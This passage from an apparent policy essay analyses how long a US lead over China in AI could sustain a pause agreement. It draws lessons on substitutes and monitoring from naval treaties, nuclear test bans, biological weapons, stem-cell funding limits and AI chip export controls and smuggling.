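The most recent evidence suggests a wider gap. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that stricter American rules on renting out chips in Asia and better defences against distillation could increase Chinese models' lag from between three and six months to about nine. It names no source for the nine-month figure, but mentions an Epoch AI comparison that put a leading Chinese model six to seven months behind an American one.

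Gan's figure of six months is therefore reasonable for today. It may be wrong by the time of a future pause, and companies also use unreleased models that public tests don't cover. His assumption about the follower's own research is harder to defend. In his main example, the follower does as much research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support, but IFP estimates that China has about a tenth of America's AI compute.

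If a Chinese programme used that tenth as well as an American one would, its research would run at about 32% of the leader's speed, instead of the 13% in the main example. Gan's nearest cases are 27% and 42%. At 27%, the catch-up time at the start of the pause is 9.1 months and cooperation ends at month 8. At 42%, the catch-up time is 7.6 months and cooperation ends at month 2.5. Chinese companies may get less out of their chips, and no single project has all of them, so the true speed could be closer to Gan's 13%. But with the same six-month lag, an agreement could last a year and a half or only a few months.

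Theft could shorten the window suddenly. In the model, diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month, but a country that stole the leader's finished AI model could close nearly all of it at once. IFP says that AI companies cannot currently prevent such theft by well-resourced states.

### Lengthening the lead first

People draw opposite policy conclusions from the same lag. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued after the release of Kimi K3 that the United States could not risk slowing AI with excessive regulation, NDTV reported. IFP takes an intermediate position and wants the United States to lengthen its lead first, to gain more time to deal with dangerous research and more leverage in negotiations with China. American companies could then shift compute to safer work without immediately losing their place.

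IFP believes there is plenty of room to do this. It estimates that export controls on chipmaking equipment have given the United States a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power, but that China's access to foreign chips reduces the effective advantage to about tenfold. Some of those chips reach China through approved sales and some through smuggling. Foreign factories may also make chips for Chinese front companies, and Chinese developers can rent American chips in other countries. According to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced NVIDIA chips in Thailand.

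IFP estimates that the tenfold advantage in compute gives the United States a lead of about eight months. Raising that advantage to more than a hundredfold would add "several months", and stopping distillation would add about seven months more. In the best case, the lead would exceed two years.

These figures are uncertain. The tenfold estimate rests on work IFP has not yet published, and the seven-month figure comes from an unnamed source in the American industry, which would benefit from the policy. The current lead and the gain from stopping distillation add up to 15 months, so chip controls and any other measures would have to add at least nine more. IFP also concedes that theft could make even the current lead fragile, and that cheaper training will eventually spread dangerous capabilities anyway.

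Gan's results support the direction of the policy but suggest a smaller benefit. The table shows how each change affects the follower's catch-up time and the combined risk if the leader uses all the extra time to pause alone.

| Change | Catch-up time (months) | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 12.0 | 29% |
| The follower's research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 | 24% |
| The follower's own research is 25% slower | 13.5 | 24% |
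| Diffusion is half as fast | 14.9 | 18% |

Slower diffusion gives the leader about three more months. This favours protecting models and methods over restricting chips, at least for a short pause by one country. Chip controls may matter more in a long mutual pause, because they slow the growth of the follower's research capacity. If that capacity grew half as fast, the simple formula would give a window of about eight months after two years instead of about five.

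The main objection is that trying to get further ahead could provoke the race that the extra time is meant to prevent. Gan describes the general problem as a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself provoke a response from its rival that leaves both worse off. China could react to tighter controls by spending more on its own chips and research. DeepSeek is already adapting its software to Huawei's chips, according to Tom's Hardware. In the model, a follower that replaces copying with its own research is more dangerous during a pause, because progress from its own research does not slow as it catches up.

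A larger lead could also make an agreement less attractive to the follower. When Gan raises the share of control that the leader would get after a race from 50% to 60%, the follower gains less from cooperating and more from cheating, and the last date for cooperation moves from month 18.9 to month 2.9. If a larger lead also increased the catch-up time, it would restore some of those lost months, but the model does not connect the two effects. Salib similarly concludes that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently second.

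A longer lead makes a unilateral pause much safer only if the leader, when it finishes, can stop its rival's dangerous work. A rival that expects this has a strong reason to race before the lead becomes too large. The United States could reduce that fear by offering terms for a mutual pause before it tightens controls, and by saying which controls it would relax once inspections began. This would give up some of the lead for a better chance that China joins. Gan's figures suggest that a second year of mutual restraint is worth more than the three months a leader gains by halving diffusion.

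## What earlier restrictions did to substitutes and to monitoring

No monitored AI slowdown has run long enough for anyone to see what it does to alternatives. The nearest evidence comes from government limits on battleships, nuclear tests, biological weapons, research on embryonic stem cells, and exports of AI chips. In all five cases, work continued in some other form. The cases differ in how well outsiders could check compliance and in whether the substitute would have grown without the limit.

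### Battleships

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000. With a few exceptions, none of the five countries could start building new ships of these types for ten years. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on how many cruisers a country could build.

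Navies responded by building cruisers of almost exactly that size. A conference in 1927 failed to stop this, but the London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the three largest navies. The treaty exempted most warships under 600 tons, so Japan designed torpedo boats just below that weight and gave them the weapons of a much larger ship. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in rough seas in 1934.

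The signatories told one another when they started a ship and how big it would be, and naval attachés could check the number of hulls. Weight was harder to judge from a distance. Several navies built cruisers well over the 10,000-ton limit, and the British got good evidence about one of these ships, Italy's *Gorizia*, only when it needed repairs at Gibraltar in 1936.

Britain would have built many cruisers without any treaty, because it had long trade routes to protect, but the treaty largely caused the rush to build cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. It was also partly responsible for the rise of aircraft carriers. Aircraft were improving anyway, but the treaty let the United States and Japan convert unfinished battlecruisers and battleships into large carriers instead of scrapping them. By the 1940s the carrier had replaced the battleship as the main weapon at sea. The limits collapsed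 because Japan wanted equality with Britain and the United States, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

### Nuclear tests

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests because negotiators could not agree on how many inspections they needed to tell small explosions from earthquakes. Each side checked the other with its own satellites, air samples and seismometers.

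American and Soviet nuclear testing moved underground after the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. By official counts, 815 of the 1,030 American tests and 496 of the 715 Soviet tests were underground, most of them after 1963. The United States had begun underground testing in 1957, so the treaty sped up a change that had already started. Fallout dropped sharply, but the development of new weapons continued.

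Monitoring improved over the same decades. Project Vela, the American research programme that IFP presents as a model, paid for a network of about 120 standard seismic stations around the world. Its researchers also tested ways to hide a nuclear test. In 1966 they set off a small nuclear device in a cavity that an earlier explosion had left in a Mississippi salt dome, and found that the cavity weakened the seismic signal about 70-fold. Negotiators could then estimate how large a test a country might hide.

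A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. The accusation arose partly because seismic waves lose less energy in the rock under the main Soviet test site than in the rock under Nevada, so formulas based on Nevada made Soviet explosions look too large. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that the Soviet record was consistent with the limit. The same year, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site.

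In 1996 negotiators completed a ban on all nuclear explosions, with plans for 321 monitoring stations. The ban has still not entered into force, but the stations already running in 2006 detected North Korea's first test, which was smaller than one kiloton. By then the established nuclear powers maintained their weapons with another substitute for test explosions, which combined computer simulations with experiments too small to start a self-sustaining chain reaction.

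Seismologists monitoring nuclear tests had an advantage that AI inspectors may lack. An explosion shakes the ground whatever the bomb's design, so better weapons did not make tests of the same size harder to detect. Seismologists also had 33 years between the partial test ban and the full one to improve their methods.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but allows research on dangerous microbes for protective and peaceful purposes. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

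The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its prohibited weapons programme. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that used vaccine and drug research as cover. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and American officials suspected an accident at a weapons plant but could not prove it. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

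The Soviet biological weapons programme would probably have grown even without the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union had worked on such weapons since the 1920s, and genetic engineering gave its scientists new ideas in the 1970s. But without inspections, the dangerous belief that the United States had a secret programme too went uncorrected. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's second-in-command, writes in *Biohazard* (1999) that he believed this until he toured former American weapons sites in 1991 and found them abandoned. Earlier visits might have removed one Soviet motive, though perhaps not the others.

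Later attempts to add inspections failed. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol because it expected inspectors to miss violations and to learn secrets from those who complied.

### Embryonic stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any tissue in the body, but researchers usually destroy an embryo to obtain them. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. The National Institutes of Health kept a list of eligible lines, and a laboratory that ignored it risked losing its grants. Officials first said more than 60 lines were eligible, but only about 20 became available to researchers. The rule didn't cover private or state money, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research.

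In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University reported that adding four genes to mouse skin cells made them behave much like embryonic stem cells. Teams in Kyoto and Wisconsin did the same with human cells in 2007. Supporters of the funding limit took this as vindication.

The timing does not support the claim that Bush's funding rule led to Yamanaka's work very well. Yamanaka worked in Japan, where the rule did not apply, and had chosen this line of research before Bush announced the rule. He did want to avoid using embryos, so moral objections seem to have mattered more than the funding rule.

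The new method also depended on the restricted research. Takahashi and Yamanaka chose their candidate genes largely for their role in mouse embryonic stem cells. James Thomson, who had isolated the first human embryonic stem cells and worked on the Wisconsin study, argued in a 2007 article with Alan Leshner that neither team could have succeeded without earlier embryonic research. A stricter limit might therefore have delayed the substitute. An AI slowdown could similarly delay alternative designs if they turn out to depend on what researchers learn from frontier models.

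### AI chips for China

The American chip controls are much closer to a compute limit than the older cases. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the United States had already begun urging the Netherlands in 2018 to restrict sales of its best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Without that pressure, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would have received its first one in 2019.

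Officials enforce the controls through licences, customers' declarations, sellers' own checks, customs records and prosecutions. They have no inspectors counting chips inside China.

NVIDIA at first designed chips just inside the US export limits, as navies had done with cruisers under their own limits. According to Epoch AI, it legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, mostly the reduced-performance H800 and H20. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made about 200,000 that year. The US government tightened the rules twice, then loosened them in December 2025 by allowing sales of the much stronger H200.

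That change had little effect on supply. By May 2026, US officials had approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips requested for Chinese companies, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. But Brookings reports that by mid-May Chinese companies had bought no H200s, because the Chinese government objected. A US official said in July that very few had shipped, and NVIDIA now says it has stopped sending them. So Chinese policy, as well as American policy, has kept foreign chips out of China since at least 2025.

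#### Output and performance

Epoch AI converts the two companies' output into the computing power of NVIDIA's H100, a chip from 2022.

| | Huawei | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power in 2026, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei has nearly doubled its output in a year, but the total computing power of the chips it produces is still less than 4% of NVIDIA's. The upper end of Epoch AI's estimates is 6%. Huawei's newest chip does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, which is two generations old.

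The main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory instead. About a third use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and only about 240,000 have high-bandwidth memory made in China. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay near 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028 if it has to rely only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

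Other evidence also points to high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck. SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of processor dies a year for Huawei if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that Chinese memory companies are earning record profits from ordinary products, but none can make high-bandwidth memory in volume.

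Forecasts of how many chips Huawei would make have been too low. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written around the time of the H200 decision, McGuire called it a very aggressive assumption that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made that many. But McGuire's broader conclusion has held up, because even on that assumption he expected Huawei to produce only about 5% as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2025 and 4% as much in 2026.

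Chinese companies have also made real progress. The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs* cites Morgan Stanley data in which chips from Huawei and its competitor Cambricon outperform the H20. This is consistent with the other figures because NVIDIA had weakened the H20 to comply with the controls. China can now replace the chips that the United States used to allow, but not the ones it was trying to withhold, and the gap with those is growing. Both McGuire and Epoch AI expect NVIDIA's best chip to be about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027, compared with five times when McGuire wrote.

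#### Smuggling

Smugglers supplied a large part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equal to 660,000 H100s reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, although courts have not yet tested most of those allegations. The rest depends on a guess that about a quarter of diverted chips are discovered. Epoch AI's second estimate, based on the number of Chinese resellers and their typical sales, was somewhat higher but broadly similar.

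Epoch AI estimates that 169,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, had earlier estimated around 140,000. Both estimates have very wide ranges.

The largest known smuggling case shows how people can defeat a simple inspection. Prosecutors allege that suppliers sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a Bangkok company for use in Thailand, and that most went to China. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, the conspirators used a hair dryer to remove stickers from real NVIDIA products and put them on dummy servers to fool compliance officers. An inspector who only read serial numbers would have counted the missing machines as present. US officials say NVIDIA should have noticed that the buyer lacked the data centre space for so many servers. NVIDIA replies that a young company's plans for growth are not a warning sign.

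In late September 2026, prosecutors charged the owner of a California company with sending more than $300 million of servers to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order of 27 servers declared for Malaysia. A co-conspirator allegedly told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China.

Investigators can find smuggling routes by comparing two countries' trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* says the difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The comparison is good evidence that trade records can reveal a large diversion. But it appeared in September 2026, long after many of the chips would have arrived, so it gives little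 reason to think that records can reveal a diversion in time to stop it.

These figures also matter for Plan A, whose inspectors would have to account for at least 98.5% of each side's chips. The smuggled chips are roughly 3% of the world's AI compute and a much larger share of China's. If China joined an agreement, it could declare them. If it didn't declare them, the inspectors would start well short of their target.

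#### More efficient training

Chinese developers also learned to do more with weaker chips. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model describes training on 2,048 H800s, chips that NVIDIA had built with slower connections between them to comply with American rules. DeepSeek's engineers reserved part of each chip for managing communication, did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and used a design that activates only a small part of the model for each token.

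The workaround for slow connections looks like a direct response to the controls. The rest is harder to attribute to them, because Google researchers had years earlier published work on models that activate only some of their parts, and every AI company wants to save compute. American companies can also use DeepSeek's published methods on far more chips.

AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models, though they may have made it harder to serve many customers. DeepSeek, for example, had to restrict access to its service after releasing a popular model. The article also cites reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be idle, so poor management may also have wasted a good deal of Chinese companies' compute. Released Chinese models lag American ones by only roughly four to eight months despite a compute gap of about tenfold,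 partly because Chinese developers could also distil American models and rent chips abroad.

DeepSeek itself says chips are its main constraint. Its founder said in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were the problem and that money never had been. McGuire notes that the company repeated the complaint in a technical paper in December 2025.

#### Whether the controls caused the growth

Critics say the controls created the competitor they were supposed to prevent. Tech Policy Press argues that Chinese firms could not build large businesses on chips that the next policy change might take away, so they invested in suppliers they could rely on. Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* makes the same claim from the Chinese side, citing a 123% rise in SMIC's quarterly profit. CSIS cites a TrendForce projection that the domestic share of China's AI chip market will reach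 50% in 2026. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, Huawei's chairman says its chips already outsell NVIDIA's in China, though he admits that Huawei cannot make enough to meet demand there.

China's push for self-sufficiency predates the controls. The Cipher Brief quotes an industry estimate of well over $150 billion in state support between 2014 and 2030, and DW describes the American restrictions as accelerating a goal that Beijing had set years before. Older types of chip offer a partial comparison, because the United States left China much freer to buy the tools to make them. Chinese capacity for these chips grew four times as fast as global demand between 2014 and 2025. Subsidies and demand were evidently enough for rapid growth without a ban on the product.

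For advanced chips, the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, but also denied SMIC the machines it needed to make Huawei's chips well. AI Frontiers argues that the second effect was much larger. With free access to equipment, SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. Nobody can verify this, but it is hard to see why SMIC would have made fewer advanced chips with better machines.

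A rough calculation suggests that even if the controls caused all of China's chip production, China would probably have less than half the new hardware that unrestricted trade might have brought it. By McGuire's figures, China provided 20% to 25% of NVIDIA's revenue before the controls, and a fifth of NVIDIA's computing power in 2026 would be equivalent to 4.6 million H100s. Huawei's whole output is 19% of that. Morgan Stanley expects Huawei to have 62% of the domestic market, so if other Chinese companies supply computing power in proportion to their sales, total Chinese production would be about 31%. Adding as much smuggling as Epoch AI estimates for 2025 brings the total to about 41%.

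That calculation leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which American rules generally permitted for four years. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that rent more than a certain amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also extends licensing to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and several other countries. It is too early to know how well it works.

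Chip controls alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI, as Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues. But the growth of Chinese chipmaking does not show that the controls failed to restrict China's compute.

### When monitoring kept up

A restriction can still achieve its purpose when people turn to a substitute, as long as the substitute lacks the feature they objected to. Underground nuclear tests spared people from fallout, which was a large part of what the public had wanted in 1963, and reprogrammed skin cells let scientists avoid destroying embryos. An AI slowdown would not achieve its purpose if developers turned to an alternative that reached the same dangerous capabilities.

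Monitoring worked best when the substitute produced a signal that outsiders could measure, and when governments had paid for research before they needed the results. Underground testing met both conditions, and cruisers met the first fairly well. Secret biological weapons met neither, because a laboratory making them looks much like one making vaccines. Chips fall somewhere in between, because shipments leave records but a chip is small, valuable and easy to resell.

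Even when monitoring was good enough, governments were slow to extend their limits to the substitute.

| Original limit | Substitute | Later limit on the substitute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Large cruisers | 1930 | 8 years |
| Nuclear tests above ground, 1963 | Underground tests | 1974 for the largest, 1996 for all | 11 and 33 years |
| Chips sent to China, 2022 | Chips rented abroad | 2026 | 4 years |

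The chip rule was the fastest, and one government could write it alone. Two rivals who both had to agree would probably take longer. In Gan's main example, a country has between six and 12 months to discover a secret advance and respond. Based on this record, an agreement would need to let officials change its limits quickly, as MIRI's draft tries to do, because renegotiating it each time an alternative appeared would take too long.

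### Where the comparison with AI fails

A navy that broke the treaty still had to build each extra ship, but a country that steals a trained model can copy it to every suitable computer it owns, and nobody can reliably recall the copies. Biology is the closest match, because microbes also reproduce and the most valuable part is knowledge, but monitoring did worst there. Training a frontier model still takes thousands of chips, and while that remains true, it is easier to find than a laboratory growing anthrax.

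AI also changes much faster. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would grow nearly fortyfold in the four years the United States took to restrict rented chips. Inspectors of an AI agreement might have to recalibrate their formulas several times a year, whereas seismologists had decades to correct theirs.

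Only a few companies in two countries are near the frontier, so an AI agreement would have fewer parties to watch than the biological weapons convention, which most of the world has joined. But with so few parties, one departure can end the restraint, as Japan's ended the naval limits. The number of developers to watch could also rise quickly if methods became cheaper or powerful models leaked.

The United States imposed the chip controls on China, which never agreed to them, had no duty to declare its chips, and had a strong reason to develop substitutes. Under a mutual slowdown, each government would open its records and sites to inspection, and if one cheated, the other could end its own slowdown. The smuggling figures therefore probably overstate how much would escape an agreement that both governments wanted to keep. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which stayed largely hidden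 for 16 years, is a better guide to what a government could conceal if it signed in bad faith.
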